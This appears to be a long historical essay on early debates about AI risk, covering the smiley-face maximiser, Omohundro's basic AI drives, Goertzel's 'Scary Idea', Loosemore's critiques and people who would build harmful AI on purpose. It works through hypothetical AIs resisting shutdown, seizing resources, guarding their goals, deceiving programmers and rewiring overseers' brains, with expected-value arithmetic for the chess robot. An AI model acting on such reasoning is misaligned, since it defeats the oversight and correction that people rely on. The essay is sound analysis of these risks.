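Suppose, for illustration, that the machine follows the second rule and that a tiny face takes 50,000 atoms. Ten billion people all smiling at once would give it a score of 10¹⁰. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, enough for 10¹⁸ faces, which is a hundred million times as many smiles as humanity could supply. A machine that picks whatever action yields the most smiles will make tiny faces, and it will go on to use all the other matter it can reach. Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".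 This would happen even though nobody in the story wanted to hurt anyone and the machine's only goal was to produce smiles.

Yudkowsky thought the programmers might be unable to correct their mistake, because a machine more intelligent than a human might resist correction and would probably win. He also thought an AI could become that intelligent too suddenly for them to act beforehand. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The team added uranium and graphite steadily, but the pile could not sustain a reaction until they had finished the 57th layer. Then each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improved itself might cross a similar threshold.

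The reactor shows that steady progress can produce a sudden change, but it is not evidence that AI has a threshold at which this would happen. The smiley-face story depends heavily on there being one. A machine that gained its powers slowly might make a few smiley faces first, and someone could notice them while the machine could still be switched off.

### The exchange of June 2006

Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky the day after the drafts went out. He said he had never proposed neural networks like the army's, and that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so it would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. He had also changed his design in 2004. One part of the new system would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, rewarded by human agreement, while another would learn how to act, rewarded by human happiness.

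On 6 June, Yudkowsky explained that he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people and Hibbard had published the idea in a peer-reviewed journal. He complained that Hibbard had described no algorithm that avoided the problem. He wrote that a network as large as a galaxy would have made the same error about the tanks if it had learned from the same photographs, and that the error looks foolish only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted. He saw no relevant difference in the 2004 design either.

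Hibbard answered that the army's network had failed at intelligence. In the smiley-face story, he wrote, Yudkowsky assumed a generally intelligent system whose part for recognising people and their emotions was absurdly unintelligent, and this caused the failure of friendliness. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of his idea, such as an AI that treats death as the worst possible unhappiness and so has no reason to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky dismissed such refinements as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", but in the same message he gave his clearest statement of the problem. A program can easily tell two pictures apart by checking whether they are identical, he argued, but to decide whether they belong in the same category it needs a rule that isn't in the pictures. If the programmers had wanted to detect clouds, they would have thought the network stupid for detecting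 tanks.

Answering Yudkowsky on 15 June, Hibbard pointed out that people agree about most categories, and that practically everyone would agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn this consensus "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". In a harsher public summary, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth, and of imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

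That accusation of contradiction fails. A machine could know that people don't count the tiny faces as smiles and make them anyway, because its goal depends on its own rule for what counts as a smile, not on theirs. Similarly, a tax adviser may know what legislators intended and still use a loophole.

Hibbard's point about consensus is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky had shown that the training pictures were consistent with the wrong rule, but not that a capable learner would choose it, and neither man had such a learner to test. If programmers kept rewarding the machine for agreeing with people about categories, it might learn something very close to the human rule. But human agreement would then become the measure, and a powerful machine could manufacture that too. Yudkowsky's example was tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!". Richard Loosemore later criticized the smiley-face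 example for reasons similar to Hibbard's.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard both assumed that the machine's builder wanted people to be happy. Their 2003 quarrel about corporations and armies hardly came up, except when Yudkowsky remarked that Hibbard seemed to consider Friendly AI fairly easy in theory and mainly a political problem.

### The blog posts of 2008

In 2008, Yudkowsky rewrote much of this for a wider audience in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *Ghosts in the Machine*, from June, is about people who imagine that an AI will read its instructions and then decide what to do about them. He repeated stories from programming tutors. One student's program for calculating a cookie recipe began by telling the computer to preheat the oven. Another student put requests in the comments, which a computer ignores. Yudkowsky wrote that no ghost inside the machine looks over the code, because the program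 *is* the AI. The chess computer Deep Blue found better moves than its programmers could, but every move followed from the code they had written.

He was mostly writing against people who expected an AI to reject its programmers' constraints. By the same reasoning, an AI has no separate inner self that would object to an evil instruction.

One commenter, bambi, noticed that people usually replied to modest safety proposals, such as an AI that only answers questions, by saying that somebody else would build an AI without the safety feature. The same objection applied to Friendly AI, since somebody else might decline to make theirs Friendly. The commenter thought Friendly AI would work only if it took over enough of the world to leave other builders no opportunity. Builders who ignored safety advice were therefore still a problem, even for people who mainly feared mistakes.

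Yudkowsky returned to Hibbard by name in *Magical Categories*, also from 2008, and insisted that "this is not a strawman position" because Hibbard had published it in a journal and then written a book about it. This time he also counted the concepts a learner would have to choose among. A black-and-white image that is 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts each image into yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. No practical number of labelled examples could rule out all but one of them. The learner must therefore narrow them down almost entirely through its inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others.

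These numbers apply to every learner, including children, who mostly do pick up the same concepts as the adults around them. A machine therefore needs a suitable bias, but the numbers don't show that it will lack one. Yudkowsky also thought it would lack one because people draw the boundary of a word like "smile" according to what they care about at the time. Somebody sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but Hibbard would not want a superintelligence to fill the galaxy with copies of the painting. New technology also keeps producing cases that nobody thought of when they labelled the examples.

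Learning the right concept would not be enough. Yudkowsky wrote that even a machine that counted as smiles only what Hibbard would, once it was powerful enough, would tear off people's faces, fix them in permanent smiles and make copies of them. The molecular faces are a technical failure, since the programmers wanted human smiles and got something else. Here the machine has understood "smile" correctly, but its builders made a philosophical mistake by asking for smiles when they wanted people to be happy.

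Some comments under the post went beyond its argument. One reader thought that the machine would behave well at first mainly to trick its programmers, since the few smiles it could earn by pleasing them were trivial compared with what it could make later. Another expected early AIs to have the selfish goal of maximising the worth of the companies that made them, rather than anybody's happiness. Someone replied that a machine with a goal measured in dollars would also make bad decisions for people unless it had a sophisticated understanding of what dollars are. Yudkowsky had given Hibbard much the same answer in 2003.

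### Omohundro's chess robot

Yudkowsky had warned in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume against what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could build a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the AI would also need a motive to build them. He said people on his own side make the same mistake when they argue that because an AI could wipe out humanity, it would.

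Stephen Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) developed ideas he had presented at the 2007 Singularity Summit. He argued that even a robot whose only goal was to play chess well would, unless its designers were very careful, resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for people's safety. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system with goals will show unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

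Suppose, for example, that the robot expects to play 100 more games if it stays on and to win 60% of them. Staying on is then worth 60 wins, and being off is worth none, so the robot will accept any way of avoiding shutdown that loses it fewer than 60 wins. If resisting takes up the time of 20 games and succeeds only half the time, the robot can still expect 0.5 × 80 × 0.6 = 24 wins, which is better than zero. The calculation ignores any injury to the person at the switch because the goal counts only wins.

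The same reasoning leads to other drives. If seizing more computers would raise the robot's win rate from 60% to 75%, it has a reason to seize them, because it would win 15 more games in every 100 on average. If its owner reprogrammed it to play draughts, its expected number of chess wins would fall to zero, just as if he had switched it off, so it also has a reason to protect its goal.

A designer could try to prevent this by subtracting 1,000 wins from the robot's total for any injury to a person. The robot would then have no reason to hurt anyone to gain 60 wins. But the designer would have to define "injury" for a machine that searches for every action the definition fails to cover, which is the same problem as in the smiley-face example.

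The calculation assumes that the robot plans over its own future and understands what the off switch does. Ordinary chess programs do neither. Deep Blue searched for the best move in the current game without considering future games, and its operators could switch it off at any time. Omohundro's argument is sound for the idealised rational agents he described, but in 2008 nobody knew how closely real AI systems would resemble them.

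### What the argument leaves open

The smiley faces and the chess robot show that a machine can cause great harm without a harmful goal if it is powerful enough and nobody can correct it in time. They are not evidence that harmful goals are rare. The figures for the chess robot stay the same if it counts battles instead of games. An army's AI would then have the same reasons to resist shutdown and seize resources, so a misspecified goal could cause harm beyond the killing its owners had asked for. Taking one of these dangers seriously is therefore no reason to dismiss the other.

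Allen made a similar point in his reply to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the risks might be rather different if superhuman AI came through self-driving cars than if it came through "our battle-ready military robots". In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky still treated malice as the harder problem with nanotechnology. He imagined a benign group of governments that successfully guards against both accidents and attacks with it. Then somebody uses the cheap new computers to build an unFriendly AI by brute force, and everyone dies.

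Yudkowsky doubted that controls on computers would prevent an accidental catastrophe, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop" and the raw materials for AI were already in people's wristwatches and dishwashers. The same reasoning applies to hostile builders as well as careless ones. He wrote that humanity was separated from the danger "only by missing knowledge", and he wanted researchers to learn how to give an AI a chosen goal before anyone built one without knowing how. If they succeeded and the method became public, people with bad aims could use it too.

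## 2007 to 2015: each side accuses the other of arguing against a strawman

In May 2007, Brent Allsop, a member of extropy-chat, asked people in each camp to write short statements of their views on AI, so that others would not have to search years of old messages. Russell Wallace replied by arguing against the distinction between Friendly and unFriendly AI. For the next eight years, SIAI's critics and defenders argued repeatedly about whether anybody held the views that the other side was attacking.

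### Wallace's fighter aircraft

Wallace began by comparing aircraft with birds. An F-22 fighter jet flies much faster than any bird, but it depends entirely on people to build, refuel and repair it. Engineers with very advanced nanotechnology might one day make an aircraft that did all this for itself, but they would have no practical reason to. He concluded that aircraft are not on their way to "bird-level flight", because machines and birds are good at different things.

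He thought "human-level" AI was the same kind of mistake, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Computers already beat people at arithmetic by a factor of a quadrillion and fail at almost everything else, so a machine need not become more like a person as it improves.
2. Nobody can rate a program's intelligence in isolation. One can only rate how well it does a particular job.
3. Jobs come from the real world, which people run.
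4. AI will therefore remain an extension of the human mind, and each new version will have to be more useful to people than the last. A machine with a will of its own, whose motives people must trust, is a human being in disguise.

Wallace's own example, the F-22, is a weapon. It has no will and hates nobody, but its designers knew it would kill people. If "Friendly" described a machine's attitude, Wallace would be right that the word doesn't apply to an F-22. But Yudkowsky had defined it by what the machine does to people, and by that definition one can sensibly ask whether a fighter aircraft is Friendly, and to whom.

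A job can also be so broad that the AI has to work out the means itself. People gave Omohundro's chess robot a job like this, and working out the means gives it reasons to resist its owners. Wallace expected engineers to avoid such surprises because they would have to understand an AGI to keep improving it and could use black-box methods only in isolated modules. But engineers kept improving the large neural networks that later dominated the field without fully understanding them, and they did not confine black-box methods to isolated modules.

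By 8 June, the thread in which Wallace had posted his argument was mostly about emotion. Stathis Papaioannou quoted a 1997 experiment in which ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the front of the brain drew cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but carried such large penalties that anyone who kept choosing them lost money. The other two paid $50 a card and earned players money overall. The healthy players began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why. Three of the patients correctly described which decks were bad but still chose badly. Papaioannou accepted that people need emotion for motivation and judgement, but he doubted that any programmer would solve a card game by first inventing a computer version of emotional learning.

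Jeffrey Herrlich replied in the same thread later that day, arguing that intelligence must have evolved before emotion because even insects have some intelligence. Both men gave reasons to think a machine could be intelligent without feeling anything, which supports Wallace, but neither discussed the people who would give the machine its jobs.

Some people did hold the view Wallace attacked, but SIAI's published work had rejected it six years earlier. A correspondent asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether psychopathic robots would kill everyone, and Aaronson replied that the question relied on far too much anthropomorphism. He wrote that an AI might be "empathetic" or "psychopathic" only if somebody had programmed it to act like a human, in which case he found both equally easy to imagine. On his account, a programmer could therefore build the film villain on purpose.

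### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, distinguished two claims. He agreed that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. The Scary Idea was the much stronger claim that an AGI would almost certainly kill everyone unless its builders based it on a rigorous theory of Friendliness. Since he could find no clear argument for this, he put one together from SIAI's writings:

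1. Somebody builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture.
2. It probably goes through a hard takeoff.
3. The superhuman system that results probably has one of the vast majority of possible designs that do not fit human values.
4. Those values are complex and fragile, so a system that does not fit them well enough will not keep people around and happy.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted the premises, but he didn't accept them. He explained more of his reasons in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), an exchange of letters with Luke Muehlhauser, who had become SIAI's executive director. They discussed a machine whose only goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Both men defined intelligence, at least for working purposes, as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals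 are. Goertzel nevertheless felt that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos".

Muehlhauser didn't know what that meant. He expected a machine with the Mickey Mouse goal to keep it, because giving it up would be bad by the machine's own standard. Goertzel replied that such a machine might be impossible to build. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so any real system would run partly on processes that had no stated goal, and it might gradually drift from its original goal towards something more sensible. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said that SIAI had none for its view either.

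Goal drift is a weak safeguard, because a goal can drift in any direction. But if Goertzel was right that goals tend to drift towards sensible ones, drift would protect people from malice. If an army gave a machine the goal of destroying the army's enemies, that goal would slowly drift towards something more sensible.

He also rejected Omohundro's drives, which he thought would appear only in a population of separate AIs competing for resources. But the chess robot would have reason to avoid the off switch even if it were the only machine in the world, because it can't win games while it is off.

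Goertzel was building an AGI called OpenCog, and commenters on his blog kept saying that SIAI had proved it would kill all humans if it reached human level. He wrote that he would stop if anyone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity, but not because of other people's intuitions. He therefore asked SIAI to publish a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea, repudiate the idea, or admit that it was an intuition.

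Muehlhauser promised to work through the arguments and write up the case for whatever he still believed. He also said publicly that the Scary Idea was "a commonly held view at the Singularity Institute" and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. This is good evidence that Goertzel had not invented the view. SIAI's written claims were milder. A paper by Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon said that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value. Goertzel called that claim almost obvious, and complained that SIAI's supporters made the extreme claim in conversation and retreated to the mild one when he challenged them.

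Defenders of SIAI thought the mild claim was enough to justify caution. Nobody knew how capable a machine had to be before it could start improving itself rapidly, and they saw no reason to risk the whole future on a guess that it would need a professor's abilities. One defender compared AGI to nuclear weapons. Before testing even a small bomb, physicists had wanted a solid theoretical reason to believe it would not ignite the atmosphere. The comparison supports checking before building, but it doesn't show that disaster is "almost certain".

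### A mind picked at random

In 2010, Salamon gave a guest lecture in a course on the Singularity that Goertzel and his father taught at Rutgers University. By Goertzel's account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its builders based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random from all possible minds had effectively zero chance of being friendly to humans.

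Goertzel said this was irrelevant, because nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a roughly human-like architecture and a goal system that looked Friendly, then raise it in a caring way and bring it into society. Salamon fell back on the point that even a small risk was worth avoiding when the stakes were so high. Goertzel reported having much the same argument with at least five other people from SIAI, including Yudkowsky.

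SIAI's defenders used the example of a randomly chosen mind to show how small a share of possible minds would be Friendly, not to predict how engineers would work. They argued that human values come from the long evolutionary history of one species, and that it would be fanciful to expect every more intelligent mind to arrive at the same ones. A builder who wants a Friendly machine therefore has to design its goals very precisely.

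Suppose that a machine is Friendly only if its builders get 100 separate yes-or-no choices right. Someone who tossed a coin for each choice would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Builders who got each choice right 99% of the time would succeed in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰), and those who were right 99.9% of the time would succeed in about 90%. Goertzel was right that nobody can judge how dangerous OpenCog is from the coin-tosser's odds. But a competent builder could still fail more often than not if a single wrong choice is fatal and nobody can correct it afterwards, so the two sides needed to argue about whether those conditions hold.

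A general who wanted an AI to obey him and spare his own side would also have a small target. But the size of a target doesn't affect which target a builder chooses, so it gives no reason to think harmful aims are rare.

Kaj Sotala, who worked for SIAI, conceded that Goertzel had "a valid complaint" and tried to restate the case without random minds. *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (Sotala 2012) assumed the sort of machine that Goertzel wanted to build, including the caring upbringing. Sotala argued that people would have to define both their intentions for it and the concepts those intentions rely on. Ordinary concepts have no fully satisfactory definitions, and a learner without human biases would probably pick up slightly different concepts. An AGI with a slightly different concept of time, for example, might destroy humanity. Its concepts would also be too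 opaque for anybody to check, and people would eventually lose control of it.

This is a much better reply to Goertzel because it applies to a design someone was actually proposing. But it has the same gap as the smiley-face example. Sotala gave reasons why a machine's concepts might differ from human ones, but he did not show that small differences usually lead to disaster. No two people have identical concepts either, and most people manage to live together, though none of them has the power Sotala expected an AGI to acquire.

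One commenter disputed the random-mind intuition. Most random computer programs crash at once, he argued, and most of the rest run in simple loops, so a mind that could improve itself without destroying itself would already be very unusual. He suggested that the simplest goal that kept such a mind from harming itself might also keep it from harming living things in general, and called this the "Greenpeace by default" argument. He considered it as baseless as the Scary Idea, and offered it to show how easily people could invent a story about random minds to suit their fears or hopes.

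A reader of the exchange between Muehlhauser and Goertzel thought the two men were imagining different machines. People on Less Wrong tended to picture a program that optimised according to a formal theory, while Goertzel pictured something about halfway between a program and a person. A caring upbringing sounds sensible for Goertzel's machine but pointless for the other, so each side could easily suspect the other of describing an AI that nobody intended to build.

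### Values that a machine would find for itself

Michael Anissimov, who had worked for SIAI for years, asked its critics why they would give up on trying to instil friendly values in a superintelligence. One critic called the question a nasty strawman, since he had never suggested giving up. He thought enough intelligence or wisdom would lead to ethics, and had asked why SIAI insisted that friendly values would not be *obvious* to a superintelligence. He then accused SIAI of promoting the slavery of AGIs, which its supporters could also have called a strawman.

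The critic was right about Anissimov's sentence. But he had just stated as his own view that intelligence brings good values, a belief SIAI had long argued against. Another participant thought an AI would notice that a goal such as making paperclips was arbitrary and would drop it. Someone replied that in a pocket calculator, the question is already separate from the machinery that answers it, and would stay separate however powerful engineers made the machinery. A machine that notices a goal is arbitrary has no reason to change it unless one of its existing goals provides a reason.

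If every sufficiently intelligent machine discovered ethics and acted on it, nobody could build a superintelligence with a hostile goal, even on purpose. Yudkowsky's view implies that someone could. The first premise in the list that Caplan answered in 2016 is that intelligence can be directed toward "any compact goal", which includes destroying an enemy. Caplan found much of the wording too full of jargon to judge, but he agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

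### Loosemore's charge against the careless-goal story

Richard Loosemore thought, in return, that the story of the well-meaning builder and the disastrous machine was a caricature of AI. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he gave mocking names to three versions of the story. The "Smiley Tiling Berserker" was the machine that fills the galaxy with smiley faces, and the "Gobbling Psychopath" was Omohundro's resource-hungry robot. The "Maverick Nanny" was a machine that tries to maximise human happiness by putting everybody on a dopamine drip, as in an article by the psychologist Gary Marcus. MIRI's FAQ gave a similar example of a superintelligence that rewires people to be happiest when they sit quietly in jars.

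Loosemore remarked that if a person proposed the dopamine plan as the best route to human happiness, most people would question that person's sanity, so it was odd to call a machine that proposed it "superintelligent". His main argument was that a machine able to overpower humanity would understand itself well enough to know that many of its concepts were vague, that its probabilities could be wrong, that its searches stopped early for lack of resources, and that its engineers' updates could have unexpected effects. If its programmers then told it that the plan was the result of a design error, Loosemore wrote, it would have to reply "I don't care" for the story to work.

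He called the assumption behind that reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, a machine treats its conclusions as final, even when it has strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong. He thought no coherent system could know that it was fallible and still behave as if it were not. He expected that a machine built that way would probably notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

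He blamed the mistake on picturing AI as a logical engine that manipulates clear symbols and pursues goals written as explicit statements. His alternative was a "swarm relaxation" system, in which huge numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The system's goals are spread through the whole network in the same way. He pointed out that nobody had built a logical AI with general intelligence, while about seven billion people were working examples of a swarm relaxation system.

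Loosemore cited the "Golem Genie" of Muehlhauser and Louie Helm as proof that his opponents believed in infallible machines. The genie is a hypothetical being that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, so Loosemore hadn't invented the literal-minded machine. But the genie is literal about its values, and it could still revise its beliefs about the world when it found evidence against them. The example therefore doesn't show that Muehlhauser and Helm believed in infallible machines.

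### Knowing what people meant, and acting on it

Loosemore's opponents had answered an earlier version of his argument in 2013. He had said that a machine too confused to distinguish human pleasure from a dopamine drip would also be too confused to become dangerous. They agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers had meant, perhaps better than the makers did, but denied that it would therefore do what they meant. They argued that it would use its knowledge of their intentions, like any other fact, to pursue whatever goal it had.

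This also answers the argument from fallibility. When the programmers tell the machine that its plan is a design error, it can believe them. It learns that they intended to build something else, but not that the plan would fail to produce what its own goal rewards, so it can doubt every belief it holds without finding a reason to abandon the plan. The three patients in the card experiment are an imperfect human example. They knew which decks would cost them money, but this didn't change which cards they drew.

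Loosemore's opponents replied that the obvious remedy, telling the machine to do what people mean, would require somebody to write that instruction in code while the machine was still too young to understand it. Programmers might tell it to adopt Friendly values once it is intelligent enough to know what they are, but they would still have to specify what counts as "Friendly". A mistake in that specification would affect everything the machine did later, and by the time the machine understood the mistake, it would have no reason to correct it. Programmers would therefore need to have solved the problem already in order to write the instruction properly.

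Yudkowsky had already made the underlying point in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), where he wrote that the program *is* the AI. In the comments on his draft, Sotala explained it with the example of hunger. People don't stop feeling hungry when they realize that hunger no longer serves the purpose it evolved for. He added that if he discovered he was a robot built by a scientist for some purpose, he would not start wanting what the scientist wanted.

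The commenter he was answering had objected that software already follows people's intentions. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route to McDonald's gets a sensible destination, although the program doesn't deeply understand the request. That is a fair point against the idea that machines always interpret instructions monstrously. But Google's engineers had built and tested the program to do this, and users could ignore a bad route.

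Loosemore also wanted "checking code" that would compare the machine's plans with its programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had liked the idea but warned that a machine whose goal was to satisfy the programmers might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to check before acting would rewire anybody before it checked. He was right about the machine he described, in which the check comes first and can veto any plan, but Yudkowsky was describing a machine that tries to increase its programmers' approval. Programmers who wanted Loosemore's version would have to make sure they hadn't built Yudkowsky's. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* ends by calling software that does what people mean "a major, nontrivial technical challenge".

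In later discussions, Loosemore relied more on the number of constraints. He argued that a terrible plan would violate thousands of them and could get through only if most failed independently at the same moment. Suppose a machine has 100 checks, each wrongly approves one bad plan in ten, and the machine goes ahead if most of them approve. If the checks fail independently, fewer than one bad plan in 10²⁰ will get through. But if all 100 learned from the same examples and share a mistake that affects one bad plan in twenty, about 5% will get through. Redundancy greatly reduces the risk from independent errors but does little about shared ones, and in 2014 nobody could say which kind an AGI would have.

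The reply to Loosemore shows that an AI can understand what its designers intended without being motivated to do it, but not that this would usually happen. It refutes his claim that the doomsday stories are logically incoherent. It is a much weaker objection to a more modest version of his view, in which engineers build systems whose goals and understanding develop together from the same training. Such systems might turn out reasonably safe without anybody proving it beforehand.

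Hibbard did propose a careless goal in his 2001 plan for machines that value human happiness. Yudkowsky told him in June 2006 that "any number of AI researchers" had made similar mistakes, and Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples instead of demonstrating a general problem. Hibbard's plan was the only well-documented case the debate produced, and he had already changed his design. Nobody had proposed the jars or the dopamine drip, which MIRI and Marcus offered as examples of how a plausible instruction could go wrong.

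### Good builders and bad ones

Loosemore and his opponents were both discussing people who wanted a machine to be good to humanity. Loosemore said so explicitly, and complained when critics of his paper assumed that the engineers would leave out an obvious safety measure. One participant defended limiting the discussion in this way. He wrote that MIRI wanted to point out dangers that did *not* come from gross incompetence or from attempts to turn AI into a weapon, and that it was banal to observe that those could be dangerous.

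That remark helps explain why safety researchers wrote so little about malicious builders. Considering a danger too obvious to need an argument is different from considering it unlikely. Hanson had earlier distinguished between whether AI projects would cooperate with one another and whether their creations would obey them, and said he couldn't tell which question "friendly AI" was mainly about. Yudkowsky told him it was the second. Someone who read only the work on that question might easily conclude that the researchers dismissed the first.

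The restriction also hid a consequence of Loosemore's position, which is that a machine that does what its makers mean will do so even when they mean harm. His checking code would compare a general's battle plan with the general's intentions and find that they matched. Loosemore might have answered that a swarm of constraints would include ordinary human ethics, but a hostile builder would choose what the machine learned from and could leave the ethics out. On Yudkowsky's opposite view, the machine may well kill such a builder. As engineers get better at making AI follow its makers' intentions, the outcome depends more on who the makers are.

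Some people hoped that the difficulty of building AI would filter out careless builders. In the comments on *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*, a post on Less Wrong, one reader summarised the argument that anyone who builds an AI from scratch has to specify its goals in a form a program can use, which requires a fairly deep understanding of the problem. Another doubted that people "smart enough to be dangerous" would also be smart enough to be safe, since "being smart doesn't protect you from being stupid". The hope is reasonable for accidents, because someone who understands how goals go wrong is more likely to notice the danger. But a builder who wants to harm people needs the same understanding, and would use it to make the machine harm the people they intended.

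## 2008 to 2019: the case that some people would build harmful AI on purpose

Yudkowsky had argued that even villains need a world to live in. Other writers and blog commenters described builders whom this reasoning would not stop. A few didn't care whether humanity survived. Many more wanted to beat a rival or keep a machine's benefits for themselves, and would accept harm to other people to do so.

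### People who would accept human extinction

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis wrote about such builders in *The Artilect War* (2005), using "artilect" to mean a machine with godlike intelligence. He expected humanity to split between "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects even if they might wipe people out, and "Terrans", who would fight to stop them. He predicted that a war between the two groups would kill billions. Cosmists could want to build artilects without hating anybody, because they think creating a superior being matters more than preserving humanity.

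Around 2010, during an argument over Goertzel's "Scary Idea", a commenter on Less Wrong listed three AIs he would be willing to build. His first choice was a machine that got on well with people. His second was one that killed everybody except him and a few tame humans, after which he would spend the rest of his life growing cabbages. His third was one that killed everyone, including him. He compared making an AI to having a child, and saw no reason his descendants had to be human.

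Another reader told him that he seemed to expect the machine to go on to do something wonderful, but that it might spend the rest of time calculating digits of pi. He agreed that this could happen and said he would try not to build a machine that cared only about paperclips. So even a builder who doesn't mind dying has to give the machine the right goal, and could fail at it like anyone else.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias who had programmed computers for decades asked why he shouldn't identify with electronic minds. He already felt closer to the Indian and Chinese engineers he had worked with than to factory workers in his own country. Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, considered and rejected this attitude. He granted that worms had evolved into apes and apes into people, that people would probably ruin the Earth within a few centuries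 anyway, and that an AI might last for millennia. But he had two small daughters, and he expected AI to kill them. This explains why Berglas cared, but it doesn't give people who lack his attachment a reason to agree with him.

A book and a few blog comments show that some people hold this view, but they don't show that anyone able to build such a machine holds it. They still weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because a person who values the machine above the species doesn't need the species to survive.

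### People who want to beat a rival

Competition is a much more common motive. Berglas thought evolution had made people competitive, so they would want AIs that could beat other politicians, companies, research groups and "dangerous nations". The officials in charge of a machine would therefore routinely give it competitive goals. In 2003, Hibbard had said much the same about companies and governments.

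Another commenter on Overcoming Bias described how this could happen gradually. A company or government gives its helpful AI a survival instinct to make it sturdier. A competitor gives its own AI the ability to copy itself. Then a government agency gives its AI a little more independence so it can hunt down and destroy the others. Each small step makes sense to the people who take it, but together the steps fill the world with competing machines that copy and improve themselves, which nobody decided to do. The commenter hoped the machines would be too busy fighting one another to take much notice of people, but the fighting could still harm people who live where it happens.

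A Less Wrong commenter pointed out that caution is also a disadvantage in a race to build AGI. If only the first AGI matters, a careful project is more likely to build a safe one but less likely to finish first.

Some invented figures show when fear of a rival's AI is a good reason to hurry. Suppose a project that hurries has a 50% chance of winning the race and, if it wins, a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If it works carefully, those chances fall to 20% and 10%. If the rival's AI would cause a disaster half the time, the total risk is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35% with hurrying and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42% with care. If the rival is only as dangerous as the project in a hurry, the totals are 20% with hurrying and 18% with care. Hurrying makes sense only to people who think their rivals are much more dangerous than themselves, and rivals often think this about each other.

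Armies already had both competitive goals and money. In *War Machines*, a *Scientific American* article that a reader forwarded to the AGI list, Singer reported that the American ground force that invaded Iraq in 2003 took no unmanned systems. Within a few years, the US military acquired some 12,000 unmanned ground vehicles and 7,000 unmanned aircraft. One robot from 2007 carried a machine gun and a grenade launcher. Operators of an automatic gun for shooting down rockets had half a second to overrule it, and few were willing to.

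The builders of these machines were real, though none of the machines was an AGI and people still chose most of the targets. Singer also described an anti-aircraft gun in South Africa that malfunctioned during a training exercise in 2007, fired in a circle and killed nine soldiers. Its makers had meant it to kill, but these deaths were accidental.

One participant on Less Wrong thought obedience would be enough. He wanted an AI that obeyed him rather than one that looked after him, and accepted that it would become a dreadful weapon of war, as he thought every technology did. Another reader worried more about AIs that people designed for aggression than about accidents, but doubted that SIAI could do much about them. It is reasonable for a small research group to choose its work by where it can make a difference, but that doesn't establish which danger is larger.

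### "Halfway on purpose"

*Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose*, a Less Wrong post written no later than May 2012, made a more careful case. It called Yudkowsky's remark about villains needing a world "exactly right", but added that an unFriendly AI can do great harm without ending the world. People who would never destroy the world, it argued, might still use an AI to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense.

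The author was thinking of what Yudkowsky had called a first-mover effect, in which one AI gets so far ahead that no other can catch up. Whoever controlled that AI would have nearly unlimited power. The author expected it to be built by a project with a rich backer, such as IBM, Google or the US Department of Defense, and considered SIAI very unlikely to build it.

The word "halfway" refers to self-deception. The author argued that people who do terrible things usually believe they are doing good, and that evolution has given humans rules for behaviour that depend on circumstances. Most people never commit atrocities, partly because they would be punished. In a war, when officers tolerate it and punishment is unlikely, some ordinary soldiers do. Before the war they would have sincerely denied that they could, because knowing what they were capable of had no advantage until the opportunity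 came. Someone building an AI may be just as sincere in promising to use it for everyone's benefit, but they make that promise before they have the power to break it.

The evidence for this was mixed. The author cited wartime atrocities, which are relevant because soldiers gain power over other people. The author also cited Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which volunteers followed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were electric shocks. But the volunteers were obeying someone more powerful, so their behaviour is better evidence of whether a laboratory's staff would carry out a bad owner's instructions than of what power would do to the owner. One commenter recalled that a fairly large share of the volunteers had refused.

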